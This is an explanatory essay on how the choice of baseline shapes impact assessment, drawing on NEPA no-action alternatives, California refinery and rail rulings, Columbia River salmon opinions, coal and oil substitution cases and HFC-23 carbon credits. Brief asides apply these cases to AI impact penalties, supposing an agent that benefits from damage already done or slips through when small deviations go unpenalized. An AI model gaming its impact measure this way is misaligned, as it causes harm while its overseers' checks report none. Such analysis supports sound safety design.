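The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is the main US statute on environmental review. For decades, agencies followed regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office. The regulations required a full review to include "the alternative of no action" but didn't define it. CEQ gave two meanings in *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981). If an agency is deciding on a new project, no action means that the project doesn't go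 ahead. If it is updating the plan for a programme that will continue anyway, no action means no change from current management. CEQ thought that comparing a new land management plan with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise".

Suppose 1,000 cattle graze on federal land and keep ten miles of stream bank bare, and a new plan would cut the herd to 900 and the bare bank to nine miles. The new plan restores a mile of bank if the baseline is the current plan, but keeps nine miles bare if the baseline is an empty range.

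"No change" means that the current management continues, and the land may still change under it. If the present herd would wear away two more miles over the next decade, the no-action forecast has to include that loss. So this is a kind of inaction baseline, with the existing policy in place of the no-op.

CEQ also wanted the forecast to include what other people would do. If refusing permission for a railway to a plant would lead the owner to build a road and use lorries, the no-action alternative should include the lorries. Agencies had to describe no action even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act. They couldn't legally choose it, but CEQ wanted it as a benchmark for measuring the other options.

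Both meanings of "no action" seem to fit when a dam's licence runs out. Suppose the dam kills 500 young salmon a year and would kill 400 under a new licence. Renewal saves 100 fish a year if no action means carrying on as before, but kills up to 400 a year if it means letting the licence lapse and stopping the turbines. If the agency renewed the licence on the old terms, the first meaning would give an impact of zero, whatever the dam did to the river.

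*Defining the no action alternative for NEPA document of continuing actions* (1995), a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, covered relicensing and similar decisions. It examined how the definition of "no action" affects the choice of baseline, and whether the requirement makes agencies consider stopping as a realistic option. A later article from the same laboratory, *Defining the no-action alternative for National Environmental Policy Act analyses*, compared the rules of ten federal agencies and analyzed six reviews of continuing activities. It found that the meaning of "no action" was clear for new proposals but ambiguous for continuing activities. It also found conflicting definitions in use, some of which hindered informed decisions.

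Comparing a proposal with carrying on as before shows whether the new terms are better than the old ones, while comparing it with stopping shows the impact of continuing at all. A review that only has to inform people can include both comparisons. Choosing between them is harder to avoid when the size of the impact has legal consequences, as it did for the refinery and the dams below.

Federal agencies now have less central guidance on this. CEQ completed the repeal of its regulations in January 2026 with *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It has also marked the Forty Questions as withdrawn. They were probably in the batch of guidance that, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026), was withdrawn effective June 29, 2026.

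The statute is still in force and, as CEQ explained in *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, amendments from that year require an environmental impact statement to discuss a reasonable range of alternatives. For the no-action alternative, the statement must include any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. The amended text doesn't specify what "no action" means for a continuing programme.

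Each agency now decides the details. The Interior Department, for example, published its own final rule, *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), in February. CEQ still offers guidance and a template for agency procedures, but Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* describes the guidance as non-binding.

### What the permits allowed

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires an agency to prepare a full environmental impact report only if a project may have a significant effect. The agency first makes a shorter study, and if that shows no significant effect, it can issue a "negative declaration" instead of the full report. The baseline used in the shorter study can therefore determine whether the agency must prepare the full report.

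In the early 2000s, ConocoPhillips wanted to make diesel at its refinery in Wilmington, Los Angeles, that met new rules limiting sulphur to 15 parts per million. The process needed more steam, so the refinery's four boilers and its cogeneration plant, which also supplies steam, would have to run harder and would emit more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and aggravate lung disease.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air regulator, treated an increase of 55 pounds a day as significant. It estimated that the extra steam would add between 201 and 420 pounds, but still issued a negative declaration. The equipment's existing permits set maximum rates of heat production, and the project wouldn't exceed any of them, so the District counted the extra emissions as part of the baseline.

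Some invented numbers show how this works.

| | Nitrogen oxides, pounds per day |
|---|---|
| All boilers at their permitted maximum | 1,200 |
| Actual emissions before the project | 700 |
| Emissions with the project | 1,000 |
| Increase over the permitted maximum | 0 |
| Increase over actual emissions | 300 |

With the permitted maximum as the baseline, the company could increase its emissions by as much as 500 pounds a day without any measured impact. The less it had been using its boilers, the more it could add.

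In *Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010), the California Supreme Court rejected a baseline that assumed all of a refinery's boilers were running at their permitted maximum at once. State guidelines say that the physical conditions when the analysis begins will "normally" be the baseline, and the court saw no reason for an exception. In ordinary operation, a boiler ran at its maximum only when at least one of the others was down for maintenance, so the assumption did not realistically describe the refinery without the project. The court called comparisons with what a permit allows "illusory" and ordered a full environmental impact report.

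The District had argued that the extra emissions "could" happen even without the project, which is true, since the company was free to run its boilers harder. But an inaction baseline depends on what would happen, and the company would be burning more fuel because of the new diesel process. If ConocoPhillips had already been planning to raise its output for some other purpose, its argument would have been much stronger.

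ConocoPhillips and the District also argued that a lower baseline would take away the company's rights under its permits and reopen permits that could no longer be challenged in court. The court answered that the company could go on using the boilers as before, but that the new project needed its own approval and the District had to know the project's real effects before deciding. Even if the company's rights ruled out some remedy, such as a lower limit on one boiler, the District would still have to measure the harm. It could then approve the project if it found that other considerations outweighed that harm.

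### Measuring what actually happens

"Actual conditions" also need a definition, because a refinery's emissions vary with the season, the supply of crude oil and the market. The lower court wanted an annual average, but ConocoPhillips objected that an average hides the peaks. The California Supreme Court let the District choose the method, as long as substantial evidence supported the choice. It noted that peaks can matter as much as averages, and that a brief lull or spike shouldn't set the baseline.

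It also warned that companies might run their plants harder for a while just to raise the baseline. In the example above, suppose the company raised its emissions from 700 to 950 pounds a day during the months the District was measuring. The project would then appear to add only 50 pounds, just under the threshold of 55. A longer measuring period makes this more expensive, because the company has to burn extra fuel for longer.

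The court was following a long line of appeal decisions. In several, a plan allowed more than anyone had yet built or used. The baseline for a large office and shopping centre in Fresno was the undeveloped land, although the zoning would have allowed an office park. The baseline for a project to divert water was the actual flow of the streams, not the minimum flow set by a federal licence.

The same rule applies when the actual activity exceeds what the law allows. The court cited three such cases. In one, illegal mining and clearing had already damaged the site of a proposed quarry, and the baseline was the damaged land. In another, an airport had operated and grown for several years without a required permit, and the baseline for its further expansion was the airport as it stood. The third concerned a school playground whose construction may have broken the city's code, and the baseline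 included the playground.

This gives a developer a reason to do damage before applying. If a quarry company illegally clears ten acres and then asks to work fifteen, the review counts only five acres of clearing. A robot restarted after breaking a vase would have the same advantage under the starting-state baseline, because the broken vase would then be part of the starting state.

Still, the rule makes sense, because a review is supposed to show what the approval would change, and refusing the quarry wouldn't bring back the plants on the ten acres. A baseline with the plants restored would be as hypothetical as one with every boiler at full power. But if the review compares the quarry only with the damaged land, somebody has to deal with the earlier damage separately, through fines or an order to restore the site. Otherwise, the company benefits from having cleared the land first.

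### When a forecast may replace the present

Existing conditions can also be a misleading baseline if they are about to change. In a later dispute about a railway, the air district that lost the refinery case gave the court an example. In the example, a plant emits 1,000 pounds of a pollutant a day, which would fall to 500 by 2020 because of rules already adopted and newer vehicles. The owner proposes a new project that would keep emissions at 750. The project cuts pollution by 250 pounds a day compared with the present, but adds 250 compared with 2020 without the project.

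The railway was a light-rail line from Culver City to Santa Monica. The authority building it had measured the line's effects on traffic and air quality only against a forecast for 2030, arguing that the population would grow and that 2007 traffic conditions would no longer exist when the line was fully operating. In *Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority* (2013), the California Supreme Court had to decide whether an agency could leave out existing conditions altogether.

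The court allowed this only if a comparison with existing conditions would be misleading or uninformative. An informative forecast or a long project life isn't enough. An agency may adjust "existing" conditions to the date when the project will open. For example, a study of how a new office block would affect sunlight could include in its baseline a tower already under construction next door. An agency may always use both baselines, and needs a justification only if it drops the existing one.

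The court reasoned that a project that helps in 2030 may cause trouble for years before then, and that people should know about that trouble before they accept it in exchange for the later benefit. An agency can measure present conditions directly, while a forecast depends on growth rates, in which small errors compound over time. In a hypothetical future, as one outside group put it, "the environment is what the statisticians say it is", while residents can also check a description of their own streets today.

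The court also worried about "gamesmanship". Justice Baxter would have accepted any future baseline that realistically measured conditions without the project. The majority replied that an agency could then choose a year 15, 30 or 60 years away, when other changes would far outweigh the project's early harm. The choice of year could therefore hide the damage even if every forecast were sound.

The baseline can affect whether a change counts as significant, even when it doesn't alter the size of the change. In the traffic study, the authority expected the railway to increase the average morning delay at one junction in 2030 from 34.2 to 49.0 seconds. It didn't count this increase of 14.8 seconds as significant, because the delay would stay below the 55 seconds at which service became unsatisfactory. If the forecast delay without the railway had been 45 seconds, the same increase would have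 taken it to 59.8 seconds and counted as significant.

The court found no evidence that a comparison with existing traffic would have misled anyone, so the authority was wrong to omit it. The line still went ahead because the court concluded that the omission hadn't deprived the public of substantial information.

California reviews also include a "no project" alternative, which describes what could reasonably be expected to happen without the approval. The state guidelines keep this separate from the baseline, so an agency normally uses something like a starting-state baseline to decide whether an impact is significant and something closer to an inaction baseline to compare alternatives.

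### A chain of dams

Young salmon and steelhead on the Snake and Columbia rivers must pass a series of federal dams to reach the Pacific, and many die on the way. Thirteen of the area's salmon and steelhead populations are threatened or endangered under the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 of the Act requires federal agencies to make sure their actions are not likely to jeopardize such species. The agencies that run the dams, mainly the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, have to consult the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which gives its conclusion in a document called a biological opinion.

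In 2000, NMFS concluded that the proposed operation of the dams would jeopardize eight of the species. It thought that hatcheries and habitat work elsewhere could make up for this, but a district court rejected the opinion in 2003 because some of the federal measures had not gone through consultation and NMFS had not shown that some of the others were reasonably certain to happen. In 2004, NMFS issued a new opinion, which found no jeopardy for any of the thirteen. It reached this finding by changing the comparison, and cited no improvement in the fish or in the dams' effects on them.

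A dam has no obvious no-op. Water has to go through the turbines, over the spillway or into the reservoir, and each choice affects the fish. NMFS invented a "reference operation", which took the dams as given and assumed they would be run in the way it thought best for the fish. But it decided that some operations for irrigation, flood control and power were compulsory once the dams existed, and so were not part of the action under review. It then compared the agencies' plan with the reference operation, and looked at the wider condition of a species only if the plan was appreciably worse.

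Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 young salmon would survive the journey if the dams stood but nobody ran them for power, irrigation or flood control. Under the reference operation 60 would survive, and under the agencies' plan 57 would. Compared with the reference operation, the plan appears to kill 3 more fish in every 100. The other 20 deaths from running the dams are counted in the baseline, not as an effect of the plan.

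In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that NMFS couldn't use the reference operation in this way. The Supreme Court had recently confirmed that section 7 covers only actions over which an agency has discretion. Congress had required the dam agencies to control floods and supply power, but hadn't prescribed how, or exactly how much. The agencies' choices about how to meet those goals were therefore part of the action. NMFS admitted that it had used the reference operation to avoid working out how much discretion the agencies had.

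The judges accepted that the dams' existence was part of the baseline, but they objected to including the dams' operation too. The idea of a reference operation is not absurd, since something has to stand in for inaction when a dam is already running. But the one NMFS used was not a strict standard, even though it was designed to help fish, because NMFS counted much of the harm on both sides of the comparison, where it cancelled out.

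### One modest step after another

The Ninth Circuit had a second objection, which would have applied even if NMFS had chosen a better reference operation. NMFS had asked whether the plan made things appreciably worse than they already were. Under that test, the judges wrote, a species could disappear gradually, in a "slow slide into oblivion", as long as each step was modest enough.

Suppose a river has 10,000 adult salmon, and officials treat a loss of up to 5% as too small to matter. Each new project reduces the remaining population by 5%, and each review uses the current population as its baseline. Every review correctly finds that its own project stays within the limit, but about 6,000 salmon remain after ten projects and about 3,600 after twenty.

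The slide can happen only if the baseline moves down with the population and harm below some threshold is ignored. The stepwise baseline also moves, but an agent with an impact penalty is penalized for every step, however small, so the penalties add up. If its designers ignored deviations below a certain size, the agent could do what the twenty projects did. Chen's insurer kept a running total of exposure for much the same reason.

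The court required NMFS to add the plan's effects to the fish's existing condition and ask whether the result would put their survival and recovery at risk. If the salmon in the example need a population of 5,000 to sustain themselves, a 5% loss from 10,000 leaves 9,500, which is more than enough, but a 5% loss from 5,200 leaves 4,940, which is too few.

NMFS objected that this would hold the dam agencies responsible for harm caused by others, and would block all federal action once a species was in trouble. The court disagreed, because an action jeopardizes a species only if it causes some new deterioration. An agency may still do things that leave an endangered species no worse off or improve its chances, but it may not push a species from precarious survival into likely extinction, or increase the danger to one already in jeopardy.

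This answer seems to depend on treating the coming years of operation as a new action. The dams had been killing salmon for decades, so the condition of the salmon before the 2004 plan already reflected past operations. If continuing to run the dams counted as no action, an agency could argue that it was causing no new deterioration, however many fish died. The court avoided that result by keeping future operations out of the baseline.

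The judges wrote that under the 2004 method, "the dead fish were really alive". They also found that NMFS had considered the fish's chances of survival but not of recovery. A species can survive for a long time at numbers too low for it ever to recover.

### The definition today

The regulations under section 7 define the environmental baseline as the condition of a species, or of its officially designated critical habitat, in the affected area without the consequences of the proposed action. The baseline includes the past and present impacts of all public and private activity there, the expected impacts of federal projects that have already been through consultation, and the impacts of federal activities and facilities that the agency has no discretion to modify.

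The last part could lead to another dispute like the one on the Columbia. A dam that an agency has no power to remove is part of the baseline, but the timing of water releases is part of the action if the agency can change it. An agency will therefore appear to do less harm if it can describe more of its routine as compulsory.

The government proposed a revision in November 2025. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025) would have officials evaluate the baseline at the time of the proposed action, as the current condition that "would reasonably be expected to occur" without the action's consequences. In *Administration Revises Endangered Species Act Regulations to Strengthen Certainty*, the growers' trade group CCGGA described the change as a return to the 2019 definition. The draft keeps the rule about facilities and activities that an agency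 can't modify. The revision still seems to be only a proposal, because the changes that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) finalized in July concern other parts of the Act.

"Current" and "expected to occur" could give different baselines for a species in decline. If there are 6,000 salmon today and there would be 5,000 in ten years without the project, a reviewer who uses today's population as the baseline would blame the project for the loss of 1,000 salmon that would have disappeared anyway. A reviewer who uses the forecast has to make sure that the decline isn't caused by the dams whose operation is under review.

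The EU directive avoids that choice by requiring both the present state and the forecast. For the plant in the air district's example, a European report would have to give the current 1,000 pounds a day and the expected fall to 500, so readers could see that a project emitting 750 would be better than today but worse than the forecast. But when a refinery or dam is already running, somebody still has to decide whether "without the project" means without the proposed change or without the whole facility.

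## Coal leases, an oil well and a railway: harm that would have happened anyway

A no-action forecast has to include what other people would do after a refusal. In CEQ's example, the plant owner would build a road and use lorries if the railway were refused. Supporters of a mine or an oil well can similarly argue that if officials say no, somebody else will dig the same coal or pump the same oil, so refusing changes nothing. This substitution argument is an ordinary use of an inaction baseline, and it is only as reliable as its forecast of the market.

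### What the market has to do

Suppose mines dig and power stations burn 1,000 million tons of coal a year, and an agency refuses a lease to a mine that would have supplied 100 million of those tons. Buyers who had counted on that coal bid for the rest, and the price rises. Other mines then dig more and power stations burn less, until the increase in digging and the drop in burning add up to 100 million tons.

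Say that each extra dollar per ton leads other mines to dig 15 million more tons and power stations to burn 5 million fewer. Each dollar closes 20 million tons of the gap, so the price rises by $5. Other mines replace 75 million tons, and nobody burns the remaining 25 million. In general,

share that nobody burns = buyers' response ÷ (buyers' response + other suppliers' response).

The table gives this case and three others, in millions of tons.

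| Extra coal from other mines per $1 | Cut in burning per $1 | Price rise | Replaced | Never burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | $5 | 75 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | $10 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 0 | $6.67 | 100 | 0 |
| any amount at today's price | 5 | $0 | 100 | 0 |

The last two rows show that substitution is perfect only if power stations burn the same amount of coal whatever its price, or if other mines can fill the whole gap without charging more. Otherwise, a refusal prevents some coal from being burned, but less than the mine would have produced.

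The harm also depends on what replaces the coal. Power stations that burn less coal may burn more gas, which also pollutes, and the replacement coal may be dirtier. If it caused a third more pollution per ton, the 75 million tons in the first row would do as much harm as the original 100 million.

### Four leases in Wyoming

In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases out federal coal, finished its review of four tracts in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The coal would keep one mine going for about four more years and another for about nine. Together the two mines dug 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of US production. Burning a year's output releases about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, equal to roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008.

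BLM compared the leases with a no-action alternative in which it issued none of them and the mines closed when their existing reserves ran out. It found no appreciable difference in national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. It relied mainly on official forecasts that showed demand for electricity rising and coal remaining the largest source of power.

Rising demand doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose the country burns 1,000 million tons today, and in ten years would burn 1,200 million with the leases and 1,175 million without them. Coal use grows either way, but the leases still add 25 million tons. BLM compared coal use in different years, when it should have compared coal use in the same year with and without the leases.

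In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming, called BLM's reasoning a "long logical leap". BLM had to assume either that losing the coal wouldn't raise coal prices or that higher prices wouldn't make other fuels more attractive. It had no evidence for either assumption (the last two rows of the table), and it gave no figures for how much coal other mines could dig, how fast, or at what price.

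One of BLM's own sources suggested otherwise. It was a 2008 forecast by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. In one EIA scenario, higher mining and transport costs made coal 52% more expensive in 2030 than in the main forecast, and the country used 16% less of it. In another, coal was 29% cheaper and the country used 7% more. A 10% price rise thus went with a modest fall in use, of about 3%. If a quarter of the coal had not been replaced by other coal, as in the first row of the table, refusing the leases would have prevented about 95 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, less whatever the replacement fuels released.

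BLM had also written that Powder River Basin coal was winning customers because it was cheap, and that any replacement would probably cost more and do more environmental damage. The claim about environmental damage might have helped BLM's case if BLM had quantified it. But by saying that the replacement would cost more, BLM conceded the price rise that its conclusion left out.

The State of Wyoming improved the argument in court by saying that other mines in the same basin would replace the coal at the same low cost, so the price wouldn't change. BLM had never said this, and in its review it had pointed to mines outside the basin. But BLM controls much of the basin, so the substitute coal might well have needed BLM leases too. The agency would then have been treating its own future approvals as a fact about the market, much as people who would restart a failed AI include that same AI in its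 baseline.

Courts sometimes let agencies rely on an unrealistic assumption. The US Supreme Court once let nuclear regulators assume that a permanent waste store would leak nothing, because the assumption concerned science at its frontier and played a limited part in a review that overstated the harm overall. The Tenth Circuit found that none of these reasons applied to BLM's assumption of perfect substitution. That assumption was central to the choice between leasing and not leasing, it made the leases look less harmful, and it conflicted with the basic economic principle that people buy less of something when it costs more. The court held that the assumption was irrational, and that BLM would have lost on the lack of evidence alone.

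The court did not tell BLM which figure to use instead, or require it to run the government's computer model of the energy market. BLM could still choose the more harmful option if it gave rational reasons. The court also left the leases in place, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts. In its *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018), BLM re-examined the no-action analysis with the leases still in force.

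BLM had similarly argued that any mistake was harmless, because it would have issued the leases even if it had found a significant difference in emissions. The court declined to consider this argument because BLM hadn't raised it in the lower court.

### An oil well in Surrey

A developer wanted to pump oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. The county council first advised it to assess the global warming potential of the oil, but later accepted a study of only the greenhouse gases that would escape from the site itself, and granted permission. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision. In *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the council had acted unlawfully, because the law required it to assess the emissions from burning the oil.

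The law, which came from the EU directive on environmental assessment, covers the "direct and indirect" effects of a project. Both sides agreed that refiners would inevitably process the oil, that people would eventually burn it, and that an established method could estimate the emissions. Lord Leggatt, who wrote for the majority, treated the dispute as one about causation and thought these facts allowed only one answer. Townsend, in *Making sense of the decision in Finch*, explains that extraction was both necessary and sufficient for the emissions. Without the wells nobody could burn this oil, and with them somebody certainly would. (Harriet Townsend is a barrister who had represented the council.)

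The UK Supreme Court decided that refining the oil didn't break the causal chain, because it doesn't change the oil's basic nature or purpose. The High Court had thought the opposite, because motorists burn petrol and not crude oil. It worried that a steelworks would otherwise have to account for the emissions of every car and aircraft that contained its steel. The Supreme Court reasoned that steel has many uses, so an assessor might reasonably decide that nobody could estimate the eventual emissions, whereas there was no guesswork about what would happen to the oil. The court also found it irrelevant that the oil would be burned far from Surrey, since greenhouse gases have the same effect on the climate wherever they escape.

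This reasoning is about particular barrels, but if the Surrey oil stayed underground, drivers might burn oil from somewhere else instead. Lord Leggatt answered this point at the start of the judgment, with figures from a 2019 report by the United Nations Environment Programme. For each barrel that producers leave undeveloped in one region, the world eventually burns 0.2 to 0.6 barrels less, so other oil replaces much of that barrel but not all of it. By the formula above, other producers respond to the higher price between two-thirds and four times as strongly as buyers do.

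On those figures, a well that produces 100 barrels raises world consumption by between 20 and 60 barrels. Yet the council had to assess the emissions from burning all 100. Counting all 100 compares the project with a world in which this oil stays in the ground and no other producer pumps more to replace it. That count describes what will happen to the oil, but a councillor who wanted to know what a refusal would achieve would also need the increase in world consumption.

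Lord Sales, with whom Lord Richards agreed, dissented without relying on substitution. He thought that, on a natural reading, the effects "of the project" did not include emissions from burning its product. Central government dealt with those emissions through national policy, and he considered it constitutionally inappropriate for a local planning authority to act on its own views about them. He also thought that requiring the assessment would be disproportionate under EU law. The majority agreed that national policy on oil production mattered when the council decided whether to grant permission, but held that the council still had to find out the consequences first.

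All five judges rejected the Court of Appeal's solution, which was to let each planning authority decide whether the emissions counted as an effect. Under that approach, two councils could lawfully have given opposite answers about identical wells. The US Supreme Court moved towards that kind of discretion a year later.

### Eighty-eight miles of track

Oil producers in Utah's Uinta Basin truck their waxy crude out in heated tankers, on narrow roads over mountain passes. Seven counties proposed an 88-mile railway to connect the basin to the national rail network, so that producers could send more oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, studied the railway's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air in an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, counting appendices.

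The Board also estimated that the extra oil could cause greenhouse gas emissions equal to 0.04% to 0.1% of the global total. The upper figure is about Sweden's share. But the Board did not fully analyze the new drilling or the refining, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set aside its approval partly for that reason. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but only four others joined Justice Kavanaugh's opinion.

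Kavanaugh held that an agency has to study the effects of the project in front of it, but not those of separate projects that may follow. If dirty water from a building site kills fish many miles downstream, the agency should consider that, because the site itself causes the harm. But it need not study houses that someone might build because of a new highway. The houses are a separate project, which breaks the chain of proximate causation, the legal term for a connection close enough to make someone responsible. This holds even if the other projects "might not materialize but for the project at hand".

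The U.S. Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies about how far a review should look. In unclear cases, such as a ski resort and a housing estate built next to each other at the same time, a court should accept any reasonable and "manageable" line the agency draws, even if the court would have drawn a different one. If a review falls short, the court need not cancel the project unless there is reason to think a fuller review might have led the agency to refuse it. That gives some support to BLM's argument that its mistake was harmless.

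### Trucks the agency couldn't stop

The decision relied heavily on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). For years, a moratorium had kept most Mexican trucks from operating in the United States beyond the border area. The President decided to lift it once the federal truck-safety agency had rules for handling applications. The agency studied the small effects of its rules, such as those from extra roadside inspections, but not the pollution from the trucks that would then arrive.

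Without the rules the trucks would have stayed out, so the rules were a but-for cause of the pollution. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the agency. It reasoned that the agency had no power to overrule the President or to keep out Mexican trucks as a class, and that an agency that can't prevent an effect is not a legally relevant cause of it. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Decision to Let Mexican Trucks Roll* objected that the agency did play a key causal role.

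Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on what kinds of inaction the baseline can include. If it can include the agency failing to write the rules, then writing them let the trucks in. But if the baseline is limited to what the agency could lawfully do, the trucks would have come anyway. CEQ's old guidance took the first approach and required agencies to describe a no-action alternative even when the law had ordered them to act.

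Justice Sotomayor, writing for three justices in *Seven County*, would have decided the railway case on this ground alone. Railways must carry any goods that a customer reasonably asks them to carry, and the Board's statute favours approving new lines. Sotomayor concluded that the law didn't allow the Board to refuse the line because of what oil companies would do, so information about drilling would have been no use to it. One Board member had thought it did have the power to refuse.

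Sotomayor's reasoning would require other agencies to study a harm more closely the more power they have to prevent it. An agency with broad authority to refuse a coal lease on climate grounds would have to consider the effects of burning the coal. Under the majority's opinion it might not have to, because power stations are separate projects that other people run.

### Harm that someone else would cause, and harm that is someone else's

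People can use two different arguments to leave harm out of an assessment. They can claim that the harm would have happened anyway, so the project makes no difference, or accept that the project makes a difference but attribute the harm to someone else.

| Argument or decision | Why the harm drops out | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| BLM on the coal leases | Other mines would supply as much coal | Would have happened anyway (the court rejected it) |
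| *Finch*, majority | It doesn't drop out | Neither |
| *Finch*, dissent | National government deals with emissions from burning oil | Assigned to someone else |
| *Public Citizen* | The President decided to admit the trucks | Assigned to someone else |
| *Seven County* | Other companies drill and refine, and other agencies regulate them | Assigned to someone else |

The first argument is a prediction that evidence can refute, as the EIA's price scenarios did for the coal. No evidence about oil markets could have changed the result in *Seven County*, because the Board had already predicted more drilling and the Court treated that prediction as irrelevant to what the Board had to study. The Court therefore didn't hold that perfect substitution is a reasonable assumption. But after the ruling, an agency in BLM's position could try to leave out the emissions from burning coal altogether, which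 may be easier than claiming that they would be the same without the leases.

The two arguments also fail in different ways when there are many projects. Suppose ten mines supply the whole market, each producing 100 million tons. Refusing any one of them prevents the burning of 25 million tons, as in the first row of the earlier table, so ten separate reviews would find a total effect of 250 million tons. But if the agency refused all ten, no mine would be left to replace the coal, and the effect would be 1,000 million tons. The sum can be far too small even when each review is accurate, because the agency assumes in each one that the other nine mines will go ahead.

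Assigning harm to others doesn't create this gap if someone takes responsibility for each part of the harm. The Utah drilling would need approval from other agencies, as the majority pointed out. But a Texas refinery that only processes a little more oil may need no new permit, in which case no review covers the extra fuel. The Board can be right that the refinery's emissions aren't its responsibility even if no one else has to assess them.

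### Pipelines after *Seven County*

Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court closely. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, report that agencies won 22 of the year's 32 main appeal decisions outright and lost three, although some of those decisions came before *Seven County*. The Ninth Circuit has extended the same deference to environmental assessments, which are shorter than full impact statements. The D.C. Circuit let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, ignore projects at either end of a pipeline to the border.

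Agencies can still lose in court if their reasoning is inconsistent. Danko and colleagues found nine cases in 2025 about the choice of alternatives, and the agency won all but one. In the exception, decided after *Seven County*, BLM had based its analysis on full development of some leases and then approved an option that departed from that standard. The Ninth Circuit held that BLM hadn't adequately explained the departure. An unsupported claim of perfect substitution might fail for a similar reason.

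Challenges to the no-action alternative have done badly. In October 2025, environmental groups told the Fifth Circuit that FERC had not properly considered what would happen without a pipeline expansion in the Pacific Northwest. Babst (2025), in *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction*, quotes the court's reply that such arguments "fall flat in the wake of Seven County". FERC's no-action analysis was brief, but FERC had described the present state of each resource and how the expansion would change it, and the court accepted that. In effect, the court let the present state stand in for a forecast, which is misleading for anything already changing, such as the declining salmon.

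A month earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld FERC's approval of a pipeline in Tennessee. The pipeline would supply gas to a turbine that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was installing to replace a coal-fired unit. The court said that after *Seven County*, "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or should be. It also said that *Seven County* had overturned *Sabal Trail*, a 2017 decision that required FERC to consider the emissions from burning a pipeline's gas. The National Law Review noted that Judge Pillard did not join that part of the opinion, which may mean that the court's judges still disagree about it.

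FERC's review counted both the closure of the coal unit and the emissions of the new turbine as effects of this pipeline, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025). But in the no-action alternative, FERC assumed that TVA would build the turbine even if FERC rejected the pipeline. The assumption was that a different pipeline would supply the gas, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter.

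The court found both steps reasonable, but they are hard to combine. Suppose the coal unit emits 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and the turbine would emit 4 million. If TVA would keep burning coal without this pipeline, the pipeline cuts emissions by 6 million tons a year. If TVA would build the turbine anyway and get its gas from another pipeline, this one doesn't cut emissions. FERC credited the pipeline with the switch from coal to gas in its emissions analysis, but its no-action alternative implied that the switch would happen without it.

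## Factories paid to destroy a waste gas: inflating the baseline

FERC had nothing to sell when it credited a pipeline with a switch from coal to gas that might have happened anyway. In a carbon market, companies sell such claims. A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equally warming amount of another gas, that a project has kept out of the air. The formula is

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions,

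where the baseline is what the site would have emitted without the scheme. Whoever buys a credit may emit one more tonne. If the project really prevented a tonne, total emissions stay the same, and if it didn't, they rise.

Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes a year. It could fit a filter, cut its emissions to 60 tonnes and sell 40 credits. Or it could persuade officials that it would otherwise have emitted 140 tonnes, and sell 40 credits without cutting its emissions. The second method is usually cheaper, and the buyer has little reason to object, because both kinds of credit count equally towards the buyer's target. The refinery in Los Angeles wanted a high baseline to avoid writing a report, but a seller of credits earns money on every tonne added to the baseline.

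A reduction is additional if it happens because of the credits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) separates additionality from the number of credits a project deserves. If a factory installs an incinerator only because of the credits, the project is additional, but the factory may still receive twice as many credits as it should.

### Waste worth more than the product

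Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gas isn't toxic, so most factories in developing countries vented it. An incinerator destroys nearly all of it, and the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the treaty's crediting scheme for developing countries, gave factories credits for incinerating it.

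The UN climate secretariat calculated in UNFCCC's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005) that, at a typical waste rate of 2.9%, burning the HFC-23 from each tonne of refrigerant earned about 335 credits. At $5 a credit, that was $1,675, or $1,500 after the $175 cost of burning the gas. At $10 a credit, it left $3,175, while the refrigerant itself sold for $1,000 to $2,000 a tonne. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) reports that credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, and that 19 projects eventually received over 540 million credits, about a third of the CDM's total.

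Officials saw the danger early, so they excluded new factories and set two caps for existing ones. A factory could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004, and only on a waste rate up to its lowest annual level in those years or 3%, whichever was lower.

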